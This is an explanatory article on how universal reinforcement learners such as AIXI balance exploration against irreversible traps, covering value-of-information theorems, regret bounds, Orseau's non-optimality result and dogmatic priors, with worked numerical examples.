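# Exploration in universal reinforcement learners: when an agent tries dangerous actions

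## Value of information and actions that cannot be undone

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and has to work out how to get more reward without being told beforehand how its surroundings work. A universal reinforcement learner is an idealised agent meant to cope with any surroundings that a computer program could describe. The best-known design is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers study it and its relatives to examine how an agent should learn, separately from limits on computing power.

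Every such agent keeps choosing between taking an action whose results it knows (exploitation) and trying one whose results it doesn't know (exploration). Exploration gives up reward now and may bring more later. It may also do irreparable damage. For example, a robot that drives off a ledge to find out what lies below learns what is there but is too damaged to use the information.

### The agent and its environment

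*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a formal model in which, at each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In Leike's example, the agent is a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

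The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. An environment gives a probability for each possible observation and reward, for every history and action just taken.

Most research assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation (the "state") and the current action, so the agent can forget everything earlier. Universal learners do not need this assumption. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which the agent earns a reward of 1 only by outputting "prime" or "composite", whichever correctly describes the number of the current time step. No finite list of states can capture this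 environment, and it never resets.

In the agent-environment loop, the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. This is accurate for a chess program but wrong for a robot, whose computer is part of the environment and can be broken. The formalism therefore has no direct way to express that an agent has ceased to exist. Cohen and colleagues mention two indirect ways to represent this. Either all later rewards are 0, or later observations and rewards no longer depend on what the agent does.

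An agent that runs for ever can collect an infinite sum of rewards, and infinite sums are useless for comparing policies. The usual cure is discounting. With geometric discounting, a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k of its face value, where the discount γ is a number below 1. The value of a policy is then the expectation of

(1 − γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the result between 0 and 1, so that an agent which receives 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5.

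Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent looks. Its effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry all but a small fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is 1%, the horizon is 44 steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and 459 steps at 0.99. Under geometric discounting, the horizon stays the same as the agent ages. Leike also lists discount functions under which it lengthens with age, and this difference affects whether an agent can make up for a mistake.

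What the agent lacks is knowledge of which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent handles this with a list of candidate environments and a prior, meaning a starting weight for each candidate, with the weights adding up to 1. After every step it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability which that candidate gave to what actually happened, and rescales. The new weights are its posterior. In symbols, with w for the weights, ν for a candidate and h for the history,

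w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(h) / ξ(h)

Here ξ is the mixture, the average of all candidate environments under the agent's weights. A single wrong prediction eliminates a deterministic candidate but only lowers the weight of a probabilistic one. The Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest value in the mixture. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent whose candidates include every computable environment, with more weight on the simpler ones.

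Leike proves that if the true environment is on the list, such an agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the correct value with probability 1. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the actions the agent takes. The agent may stay wrong forever about an action it never takes, because its history contains no evidence about that action.

### What information is worth

In decision theory, the value of information, which Ronald Howard worked out in *Information Value Theory* (1966), is the agent's expected utility if it decides after learning something, minus the expected utility of its best decision without that information. Information that could not change the decision has no value.

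A year later the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never has negative value. Suppose an agent can either pick one of several acts now, or learn the answer to some question and then pick from the same acts. Good's result is that

best expected utility now ≤ average, over the possible answers, of the best expected utility given that answer

The proof relies on the fact that whichever act looks best now will still be available after every answer. An agent that ignored the answer and took that act anyway would do exactly as well, on average, as if it had never asked. An agent that switches only when the answer makes another act look better therefore does at least as well on average, and strictly better if there is some chance that the answer changes its choice. A particular answer may still mislead the agent and leave it worse off than if it hadn't asked.

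Others saw this before Good. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage with the same result in 1954 and extends it to evidence that is itself uncertain. Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published some sixty years after his death, already contains a proof. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

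Philosophers disagree about how widely the theorem applies. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its conclusion, stated without conditions, plainly false and examines the presuppositions of the proof. Wheeler describes the customary Bayesian answer, which is that the supposed exceptions all hide some loss from learning, and that once this loss is counted the agent faces an ordinary trade-off. On either view, the theorem holds only if asking involves no loss, does not change the facts on which the success of the acts depends, and leaves those acts available afterwards.

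A reinforcement learner that explores can easily violate all three conditions of Good's theorem at once. It can only learn what an untested action does by taking it, so the act that provides the information also has effects. Those effects may reduce the agent's reward, and they may also remove the choices that would have made the information useful. Good's theorem therefore gives such an agent no general reason to explore.

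### One untested action, worked through

In a small example, an agent has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and an untested action that gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent assigns probability p to the untested action giving 1. Taking the safe action teaches it nothing about the untested action, so p stays the same however long the agent waits. Trying the untested action once reveals which reward it gives.

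Suppose the agent can go back to the safe action after a bad try. With probability p the untested action is good, the agent keeps taking it, and the value is 1. With probability 1 − p the agent gets nothing for one step and then returns to 0.5 per step, which is worth γ × 0.5. Trying is therefore worth

p + (1 − p) × γ × 0.5

and staying with the safe action is worth 0.5. The two are equal when p = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). At a discount of 0.9 that is 1/11, or about 0.09. At 0.99 it is about 0.01, so a patient agent should try the action even if it thinks the odds are fifty to one against. One lost step is a trifle when hundreds of later steps count nearly as much.

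Now suppose the bad outcome is permanent, so that after a bad try the agent receives 0 forever, whatever it does. The value of trying is then p, because the bad case contributes nothing, and trying is better than not trying only if p exceeds 0.5. This threshold does not depend on the discount, because the loss lasts as long as the gain would have.

In Good's ideal case, somebody tells the agent the answer before it chooses. At p = 0.5, the expected value would then be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is 0.25 more than the safe action gives. An agent that has to find out by trying gains less. In the recoverable version, with a discount of 0.9, it risks one step of safe reward, an expected loss of 0.025, which reduces the gain to 0.225. In the permanent version, it risks all future safe reward, an expected loss of 0.25, which reduces the gain to zero.

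The gap between the recoverable and permanent cases widens if the agent's horizon grows with age. The loss from one step then shrinks towards zero as a share of future reward, and so does the threshold for p in the recoverable case. The agent will therefore eventually find it worthwhile to try any recoverable action it considers at all promising. In the permanent case, the threshold stays at 0.5 however old the agent is.

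### Bits and rewards

Information gain is another measure of what an action reveals, and it doesn't depend on reward. It is the drop in the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. That uncertainty is the entropy of the agent's weights on the candidate environments, −Σ w log₂ w, in bits. If two candidates are equally likely, the agent has one bit of uncertainty, and it gains that bit when it finds out which one is true.

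Information gain differs from surprise. An agent that knows a coin is fair can't predict the next toss, but it gains no information from seeing it, because all its candidate environments give the toss the same odds. Leike reports that this is why agents that seek unpredictable observations get distracted by noise instead of working to tell environments apart. A Bayesian agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move, since otherwise it would have moved them already, but it can predict how far they are likely to move. An information-seeking agent maximises this expected distance.

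In the example, the information gain is the same whether or not the bad outcome is permanent, but the value is very different. The figures below use a discount of 0.9.

| How the agent finds out | Bits gained at p = 0.5 | Change in value at p = 0.5 | Bits gained at p = 0.2 | Change in value at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tells it before it chooses | 1 | +0.25 | 0.72 | +0.10 |
| It tries once and can go back | 1 | +0.225 | 0.72 | +0.06 |
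| It tries once and a bad outcome is permanent | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | −0.30 |

The changes are relative to staying with the safe action. At p = 0.2, the permanent version still offers nearly three quarters of a bit, and an agent that cared only about information would choose it as readily as it would get the answer from a bystander. A reward-maximising agent would refuse because it would be giving up 0.3 of a possible 1 for knowledge it could never act on.

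So an exploration rule that values actions only by the bits of information they yield has no built-in caution about permanent harm. A rule that values them by expected reward has some, but that caution is only as good as the agent's estimate of p. The example supplied p, but in a real decision the agent has to estimate it. If nobody has tried the action, the estimate can come only from the prior and what the agent has seen of related actions.

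### Traps, and a choice between two doors

A trap is a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which it can no longer reach the value it could have had. In the extreme case, called hell, the agent receives reward 0 forever, whatever it does. In heaven, it receives reward 1 forever, whatever it does. Heaven is also inescapable, but the agent loses nothing by being stuck there because no higher reward is possible.

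*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a precise test for traps in Markov decision processes with finitely many states. The test compares the best value attainable from a state with the best value attainable after taking a given action there, as the discount approaches 1 and the effect of any temporary loss vanishes. If a gap remains in this limit, the action destroys value in the long run and leads into a trap. The untested action above passes if the agent can go back, since losing one step makes no difference in the limit. If a bad outcome is permanent, the action fails in the bad case because the gap between 0.5 and 0 remains at every discount.

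An environment without traps is called ergodic if every state can be reached from every other, so that no mistake is final. Definitions vary slightly in strictness. Leike reserves "ergodic" for environments in which the agent gets from any state to any other no matter what policy it follows, and uses "weakly communicating" for those in which some policy will get it there. Cohen and colleagues use "ergodic" for the looser condition, which is enough to rule out disasters as long as the agent can discover the way back.

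Theorists compare agents across environments by their regret, which is how much less undiscounted reward an agent collects in its first m steps than it would have by following the best policy for the true environment from the start. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average loss per step goes to zero, which theorists treat as a sign that the agent has learned its environment. If regret grows in proportion to m, the agent keeps losing reward at a steady rate forever.

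Traps make it impossible to guarantee low regret in every environment, as shown by an example Leike takes from Hutter's 2005 book. An agent must choose between two doors at the first step. In environment A, the left door leads to hell and the right door to heaven, and in environment B the doors are swapped. The agent has seen nothing before it chooses, so it cannot tell A from B. If it goes left, its regret after m steps is m in environment A and 0 in environment B. If it goes right, its regret is 0 in A and m in B. If it tosses a fair coin, its expected regret is m/2 in both environments, which still grows in proportion to m. Any other odds raise the expected regret above m/2 in one of the two.

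Neither better reasoning nor more computing power would help the agent with the two doors, because its first reward teaches it everything there is to know (a full bit if it began with even odds), and after that no action affects anything. The difficulty lies in the pair of environments. A theorem in Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* is consistent with this. It shows that if any policy can bring its average value up to that of an informed agent in every environment of a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class does so too. Such a policy exists for ergodic Markov decision processes. None exists for the two doors, so a Bayesian agent can't achieve this there either.

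One possible response is to adopt a weaker standard, such as asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent approach the best value still attainable from its current situation. An agent in hell meets this standard perfectly, because no action there would do better. Regret is a stricter standard because it is always measured from the start.

### How most regret theorems avoid the problem

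The literature nevertheless contains many proofs of low regret. Kosoy sorts most of them into those that assume an environment without traps and those that divide the agent's life into episodes.

A regret bound by Peter Auer and colleagues, which Leike quotes, depends on the assumption that the environment has no traps. For an ergodic Markov decision process with S states and A actions, the regret after t steps is at most of the order of d × S × √(A × t), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the diameter, roughly the average number of steps needed to get from one state to any other. Because the bound grows with the square root of t, the average regret per step tends to zero. But a trap is a state with no way out, so an environment that contains one has an infinite diameter, and the bound no longer limits the regret.

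*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a condition called recoverability for environments that are not Markov. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy until time t and then switches to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the agent's value from then on and the value it would have had by behaving optimally all along shrinks to zero as t grows. Whether this happens can depend on the effective horizon. Under geometric discounting the horizon never lengthens, so an agent that needs ten steps to recover from a bad situation loses the same share of value at any age. Leike and colleagues note that even weakly communicating environments then fail the condition. If the horizon grows, the share lost in those ten steps eventually becomes negligible, and weakly communicating environments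 with finitely many states satisfy the condition.

In the simplest version of episodic learning, somebody returns the agent to the starting state after each episode, so no mistake can outlast the episode in which it happens. In another version there is no reset, and the theorist calculates regret for each episode by comparing what the agent did with what the optimal policy would have done from the state where the agent began that episode. A fall into a trap then counts against the agent only once. Later episodes start inside the trap, where the optimal policy is stuck too, so regret can stay low although the agent never gets out. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret in this sense, if they cover a broad enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they come across, because they include a phase of random exploration.

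Both assumptions are reasonable for a video game or a robot arm in a simulator. Kosoy gives spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as examples where both fail, in cases where no simulation is faithful enough to train in. Cohen and colleagues draw a contrast with statistics, where an algorithm that assumes Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has some other shape. An algorithm that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically in a world where some are not, because its design doesn't account for catastrophe.

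Kosoy concludes that an agent can overcome the problem only with prior knowledge about its environment. She considers this a modest requirement for any task people can already do, because those people have the knowledge. The hard part is getting it into the agent, either by writing it as mathematics beforehand or by keeping a person involved while the agent learns.

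## AIXI: exploring only when it expects to gain

AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment, only a preference for simple explanations. It has no list of forbidden actions and no supervision while it learns, so whether it ever tries something dangerous depends on how it initially weights those explanations and how it plans.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI's preference for simplicity has an exact form. Each computable environment ν starts with a weight proportional to 2^−K(ν), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Leike gives an equivalent definition that adds up programs directly:

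ξ(h) = sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that reproduce the history h

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits. A program reproduces a history if it takes the agent's actions as input and outputs exactly the observations and rewards the agent received.

The other half of the definition is the planning rule. With geometric discounting, the value of the best plan after history h is

V(h) = max over actions a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) × r + γ × V(h, a, e)]

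The sum is over every possible result e of the action, where e consists of an observation and a reward r. AIXI takes the action that achieves the maximum.

The last term, V(h, a, e), is the value of carrying on after result e. The agent calculates it with the weights it would have after seeing e. If an action would reveal something useful, the agent can choose better afterwards, and V is higher for the histories that follow. The formula therefore includes the value of information, so AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore.

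Many practical learners have an explicit rule for exploring. They act on their best guess most of the time and occasionally pick an action at random, or they add a bonus to the reward for anything new. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AIXI with the bonus method. A novelty bonus rewards any surprise, while AIXI explores only if it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment. The paper says that AIXI solves the exploration problem "automatically, or rather, implicitly". This is true in the sense that no other policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, but it doesn't guarantee that AIXI does well in its actual environment.

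### When a risky action is worth trying

The example of the safe and the untested action needs only one more possibility to show how AIXI treats danger. The safe action still pays 0.5 at every step. The untested action now leads to one of three outcomes:

- with probability g, a reward of 1 at every step from then on;
- with probability q, a trap in which the agent's value is L from then on;
- otherwise a harmless failure, which costs one step at reward 0 before the agent goes back to the safe action.

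Trying is better than staying with the safe action if

g + (1 − g − q) × γ × 0.5 + q × L > 0.5

which is the same as

q < [g × (1 − γ/2) − (1 − γ)/2] / (γ/2 − L)

The top of the fraction is what the agent expects to gain if there is no trap. The bottom is how much worse a trap is than a harmless failure. At a discount of 0.99 the condition becomes q < (0.505g − 0.005)/(0.495 − L), which gives these limits:

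| Chance of lasting reward 1 (g) | Highest acceptable chance of a trap if L = 0 | Highest acceptable chance of a trap if L = −30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |
| 5% | 4.1% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 0.31% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.81% |

In the middle column, the agent accepts a 4% chance of losing all its reward for ever in exchange for a 5% chance of doubling it. It does so because reward cannot fall below 0. An agent that already gets 0.5 loses 0.5 per step in hell and gains 0.5 per step in heaven, so the worst catastrophe it can represent is no bigger than the best success. As the discount approaches 1, a harmless failure matters very little and the condition for L = 0 reduces to q < g. A very patient agent therefore takes the gamble whenever heaven is more likely than hell.

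With L = −30, the trap is 61 times as bad as the success is good, and the agent becomes much more careful. But L cannot be −30 if rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Leike points out that a designer can multiply all rewards by a positive number and shift them without changing which policy is optimal, so the interval itself does no harm. The agent's caution depends on where the designer places ordinary life within it. To represent a trap of −30 on a scale from 0 to 1, the safe action would have to give a reward of about 0.984, which leaves less than 2% of the scale for improvements.

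Impatience can also keep the agent out of the trap. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with g = 5% refuses the action even if q is zero, because g is below the threshold of 1/11 for a recoverable action. The agent isn't refusing out of caution about the trap, and it would accept the same gamble at a higher g.

The risk also accumulates over repeated gambles. Suppose an agent with a discount of 0.99 keeps meeting new untested actions, each with a 5% chance of lasting reward 1 (heaven), a 4% chance of lasting reward 0 (hell) and a 91% chance of a harmless failure. Trying each one is optimal by the agent's own estimates, so it continues until one of the permanent outcomes happens. It ends up in heaven with probability 5/9 and in hell with probability 4/9.

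AIXI is much more careful if it knows of a safer way to find out what an untested action does. Suppose it can first spend one step, with reward 0, on an inspection that reveals which of the three outcomes would follow. With g = 5%, inspecting has an expected value of 0.99 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 0.520, however likely the trap is. Acting without inspecting is better only if q is below about 0.1%, compared with 4.1% when AIXI knows of no inspection. Nobody has to program the agent to inspect first, because its planning rule compares both plans and picks the better one.

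### An agent that stops exploring

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a Bayesian agent stops exploring although nothing in its environment can hurt it permanently. The agent has two actions. Action 0 always yields a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either yields 0 for ever, or yields 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onwards. The agent assigns a weight of 1/2 to the possibility that action 1 yields 0 for ever, and a weight of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible starting step i = 0, 1, 2, .... The discount factor is 0.9.

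At step 0, the chance that action 1 already pays is 1/4. If the agent tries it once and goes back to action 0 after a failure, it can expect

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

Never trying has a value of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues don't work out the Bayes-optimal policy, but this comparison shows that a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early on.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. That rules out every starting step up to 100. The chance that action 1 will never pay rises to 102/103, and only 1/103 remains for all later starting steps together. Another try, at whatever later step, is then worth at most

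102/103 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

This estimate is generous because it assumes the agent gets the maximum value in every case where action 1 ever gives a reward. It is still less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again.

The example works with fewer than a hundred steps. After a failure at step t, the chance that action 1 will ever yield a reward is 1/(t + 3), and with a discount factor of 0.9, another try is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 1/11. A single failure at step 8 or later therefore ends exploration for good. If action 1 starts yielding rewards at step 200, the agent keeps collecting 0.5 per step forever when it could have had 1.

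The agent expects to lose very little by not exploring further. After the failure at step 100, it assigns a probability of at most 1/103 to there being anything left to find, and finding it would add at most 0.5 to its value. But its regret relative to an agent that knows the answer may grow without limit.

### Learning only about its own actions

More experience will not help this agent, because all the experience it collects is about action 0. Its mixture's predictions can therefore be excellent for the actions it takes but remain poor for others.

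If the true environment μ is among the candidates with starting weight w(μ), then for every history h

ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) × μ(h)

because the mixture is a sum and μ is one of its terms. So the mixture never gives the actual history less than a fixed fraction of the probability that the truth gives it. Measured in bits, its predictions can fall short of the true environment's by at most log₂(1/w(μ)) in total, however long the agent lives. If the truth started with a weight of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits. An agent that runs for ever has to spread those 20 bits over infinitely many steps, so its errors fade away. This is the reason behind Leike's theorem that the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the correct value.

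The history h contains only the results of actions that the agent took. If two candidates agree about those results, they give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. In the example, "action 1 gives reward from step 200" starts out 40,602 times less likely than "action 1 never gives reward". If the agent takes action 0 for a million steps, the ratio is still 1 to 40,602, even though one of the candidates may have been wrong for most of that time.

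AIXI can learn something about actions it avoids. A robot that has watched crates fall off a ledge has good reason to expect it would fall too, because the short programs in its mixture apply the same law to crates and robots. But this inference depends on the environment having such regularities and on the prior favouring them, and the convergence theorem does not guarantee it.

The agent's remaining errors are mostly underestimates, because it eventually tries any action it overrates and discovers the error, but it avoids actions it underrates and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. In an environment without traps, this leaves the agent too timid in the long run. Where there are traps, the agent may not recover from taking an overrated action, so underrating actions is the only kind of error it can safely make.

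According to Leike's analysis, the fault lies in how the agent chooses actions, not in how it draws conclusions. If another policy explores enough, a Bayesian agent that sees the resulting history learns enough to act optimally.

### Settling on the worse arm

Economists studied this problem decades before AIXI was defined. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), Michael Rothschild considered a shop that can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at either. The shop learns about a price by charging it and seeing whether customers buy. This is a two-armed bandit problem, named after a slot machine with two levers and unknown odds. Rothschild showed that a shop that maximises its expected discounted profit eventually settles on one price for ever, and that with positive probability it settles on the less profitable one.

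The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simplified version where one arm's reward is known. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The other arm gives either 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 is 2/3 if the arm is good and 1/3 if it is bad. The player starts with even odds that this arm is good. Each 1 doubles those odds, and each 0 halves them.

At a discount of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal player keeps pulling the uncertain arm until losses outnumber wins by two. The odds are then four to one against the arm being good, and the player switches to the safe arm permanently, because pulling the safe arm gives it no new evidence about the uncertain one. If the uncertain arm is good, the player still abandons it with probability 1/4. A more patient player, with a discount of 0.99, switches only when losses outnumber wins by five, and the probability of abandoning a good arm falls to 1/32.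 At 0.999, the deficit is eight and the probability is 1/256. The probability stays above zero for any discount below 1.

This is an ordinary problem with no traps, fixed odds, and the truth among the possibilities the player considers. Simple rules do learn which arm is better. One that Leike mentions pulls a random arm at step t with probability 1/t and otherwise pulls the arm that looks best. It keeps sampling both arms forever, and for a player who discounts the future, the extra samples eventually lose more reward than they gain.

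### Orseau's proof

In the bandit, the player abandons the better arm only after bad luck. AIXI can fail to do well even on average over time, despite its enormous list of candidates. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, showed that AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, whatever prior the designer fixes in advance. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, report that Hutter had conjectured the opposite. They call Orseau's result somewhat surprising, since researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way.

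Leike restates Orseau's 2013 version of the theorem and gives a short proof. In the environment he constructs, one action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and the other sends the agent on a detour with no reward. A detour that begins at step t lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the agent's discounted future remains. With a discount factor of 0.99, a detour from step 100 takes 459 steps and one from step 1,000 takes 688.

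The proof asks what would happen if the agent took the detour again and again without end.

1. Each time the agent sets out at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which tends to zero.
2. The agent predicts the results of its own actions better and better, so its own estimate of that value must tend to zero as well.
3. The true environment is deterministic and has predicted everything correctly, so its weight in the mixture never falls below the starting weight w.
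4. In the true environment, always taking the safe action is worth 0.5. The agent's best plan is therefore worth at least w × 0.5 by its own estimate, at every step.

A number that tends to zero can't stay above w × 0.5 forever, so the agent must eventually stop taking the detour and stick to the safe action for good.

The proof then uses a second environment, which behaves the same way until the agent has stopped exploring. After that, the action the agent has abandoned would give the maximum reward. This environment is also computable, since a program for it only needs to include the step at which the change happens. The agent never sees the change and keeps receiving 0.5 while the best attainable value is 1. Because this gap remains at every later step, averaging over time doesn't remove it, so AIXI fails even the weak version of asymptotic optimality. According to Leike, Orseau calls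 this the "good enough effect".

Asymptotic optimality requires success in every environment of the class, and the class of all computable environments contains many that may seem unfair, such as one that changes just after the agent has stopped exploring. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that AIXI will eventually do well, but it doesn't show that AIXI would do badly in a typical environment.

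Stronger guarantees are possible for narrower classes of environments. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent becomes optimal if its candidates are all ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and its effective horizon grows without limit. As the horizon grows, the steps the agent needs for exploring become a negligible share of the future. Leike notes that the guarantee does not hold if the horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting.

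### A considered bet, or an error that nobody corrects

*Musings on Exploration*, an openly polemical essay, defends AIXI's behaviour. It lists actions that no sensible agent should try just to see what happens, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits. An agent that never stops exploring in a world with irreversible traps is certain to end in catastrophe. On this view, an agent should explore only if it believes that the action won't lead into a trap and that the information gained will outweigh the temporary loss. AIXI only approximates this standard, because by the inequality above it will accept a 4% chance of a trap if the reward is large enough.

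The essay adds that AIXI would consider any extra exploration a mistake. AIXI's policy by definition has the highest value in its mixture, so adding occasional forced experiments can't raise that value, and an agent able to edit its own code would delete them. One commenter replies that an agent would keep the experiments if it recognised that they were useful. AIXI has no reason to, because its plan already includes every experiment whose expected benefit it thinks outweighs the expected loss. Leike makes the related observation that the agent is consistent, in that when it reaches a certain history, it does what it had planned from the start to do there. For example, the player who walks away from the bandit after two losses had always planned to stop at that point.

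Cohen and colleagues, who prove that agents guaranteed to learn end up destroyed or incapacitated, likewise call AIXI's decision to stop reasonable.

The objection is that AIXI relies on its prior to estimate what it would gain from an untried action, so its decision to explore is only as good as that prior. Leike concludes that the agent keeps the prior's bias indefinitely because it doesn't explore enough to remove it. With an unfavourable prior, AIXI may even follow a fixed policy forever because it expects any deviation to turn out badly. An observer who sees AIXI avoid an action can't tell whether the action is harmful or the prior merely rated it poorly.

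*Musings on Exploration* concedes that AIXI can lock itself into bad hypotheses in this way, and suggests that the agent should consult a person early on. It argues that the problem should fade later because most dangers leave clues elsewhere. For example, small nuclear tests are evidence about what a full arsenal would do. If the agent wrongly fears a harmless action, its hypothesis needs an extra law of physics that applies only to that action. Such a law takes more bits to describe, so AIXI's prior gives the hypothesis less weight. This argument is plausible for a world with a few general laws, but nobody has proved that the problem fades in the real world. The argument doesn't contradict Orseau's theorem, which covers worlds without such clues.

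A commenter on the essay questions whether "trap" is a property of the environment alone. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If these are the odds in a single random environment, A is the better choice and an agent that takes it has made no mistake. But the same odds can also describe uncertainty over several environments, in each of which the outcomes of A and B are already settled. In some of these environments A leads to hell and B leads to heaven, and there the regret of an agent that takes A grows without limit. If the outcomes of A and B are independent, an agent that knew both would reach heaven 85% of the time. The Bayes-optimal agent reaches it 70% of the time under either description, because its choice depends only on the mixture.

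This weakens one complaint against AIXI, because here, as with the two doors, no agent could match a fully informed one. It doesn't weaken the other, because the 70% is the agent's own estimate and may be wrong. The commenter's most extreme example has both problems. A controlled collapse of the vacuum might be the only way to escape the heat death of the universe, and the only way to learn whether it would work might be to run experiments that could set off an uncontrolled collapse. An agent with a probability for each possible kind of vacuum still has a well-defined best action, but it can't safely check those probabilities first.

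## How the prior and the reward scale change what AIXI dares to do

AIXI's estimate of what an untried action will do comes mostly from its prior, and the theory leaves part of that prior to the designer. The designer also decides which numbers to use as rewards, and this choice can determine whether the agent avoids its own destruction or seeks it.

### Simplicity depends on the language

AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Any universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run every program, can serve as the language. A program for one such machine will run on another if a translator is added in front of it. The translator has a fixed length, so changing the language makes programs longer by at most a fixed number of bits.

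If an agent only makes predictions, the choice of programming language that defines its prior does little harm. An agent that guesses the next bit of a computable sequence makes at most a fixed multiple of as many mistakes as there are bits in the shortest program for that sequence, so a poor language adds only a limited number of mistakes over the agent's whole life. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) records the usual response to the complaint that such priors are arbitrary, which is that different priors converge as data accumulate.

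Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad prior can keep an acting agent from ever making the observation that would correct it. A predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed.

### A prior that punishes disobedience

Their main example is the dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI follow almost any policy the designer likes. The construction has three steps.

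1. Choose a computable policy, such as "always take the safe action", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ.
2. Define a punishing environment. It gives every observation and reward the same probability as ξ does, as long as the agent has done only what the policy prescribes. At the first deviation it sends the agent to hell.
3. Make a new mixture that gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number.

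The new mixture is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight through ξ, and a suitable choice of language produces this mixture. With ε = 0.1, the punishing environment has weight 0.5 and ξ has weight 0.05. The theory permits weights that add up to less than 1. After rescaling, the agent puts about 91% of its belief in the punishing environment and 9% in ξ.

Following the policy never changes these figures, because the punishing environment and ξ agree about everything an obedient agent sees. After any obedient history h, the belief in the punishing environment is

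(1/2) × ξ(h) / [(1/2) × ξ(h) + (ε/2) × ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε)

The history cancels out. An agent that has obeyed for a million steps is exactly as afraid as it was at the start.

Leike and Hutter's theorem states that the agent's only optimal action is the one the policy prescribes, for as long as ξ gives the policy a value above ε. The proof compares two numbers. Obeying is worth at least what ξ says the policy is worth, because the punishing environment agrees with ξ about obedient histories, and by assumption this is more than ε. Deviating is worth 0 if the punishing environment is the true one, and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most

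1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. With ε = 0.1, deviating is worth at most about 0.091, and the agent conforms whenever it expects more than 0.1 from the policy.

In the earlier example of a safe action worth 0.5 and a recoverable untested one, an ordinary agent with a discount of 0.99 tries the untested action at a 1% chance of success. Under the dogmatic prior, the agent would value the untested action at 0.091 and not try it, even if ξ assigned probability 1 to it yielding a reward of 1 forever. Leike later reworked the proof with weights of 1 − ε and ε, here 90% and 10%, and reached the same conclusion.

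A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even on simple tasks. If the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy imposed by the prior gets every third bit right, AIXI keeps following that policy for an average reward of 1/3, while coin tossing would earn 1/2. In a bandit problem, it can stay on any arm that sometimes gives a reward. The shopkeeper in Rothschild's model gave up the better price only after bad luck, but an agent with a dogmatic prior may never try the better option.

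### When the agent breaks out

The threat stops deterring the agent once following the policy is worth almost nothing. The exact threshold depends on the value ξ assigns to the best alternative. If that value is 0.5 and ε = 0.1, deviating is worth about 0.045, so the agent will keep following a policy worth only 0.05.

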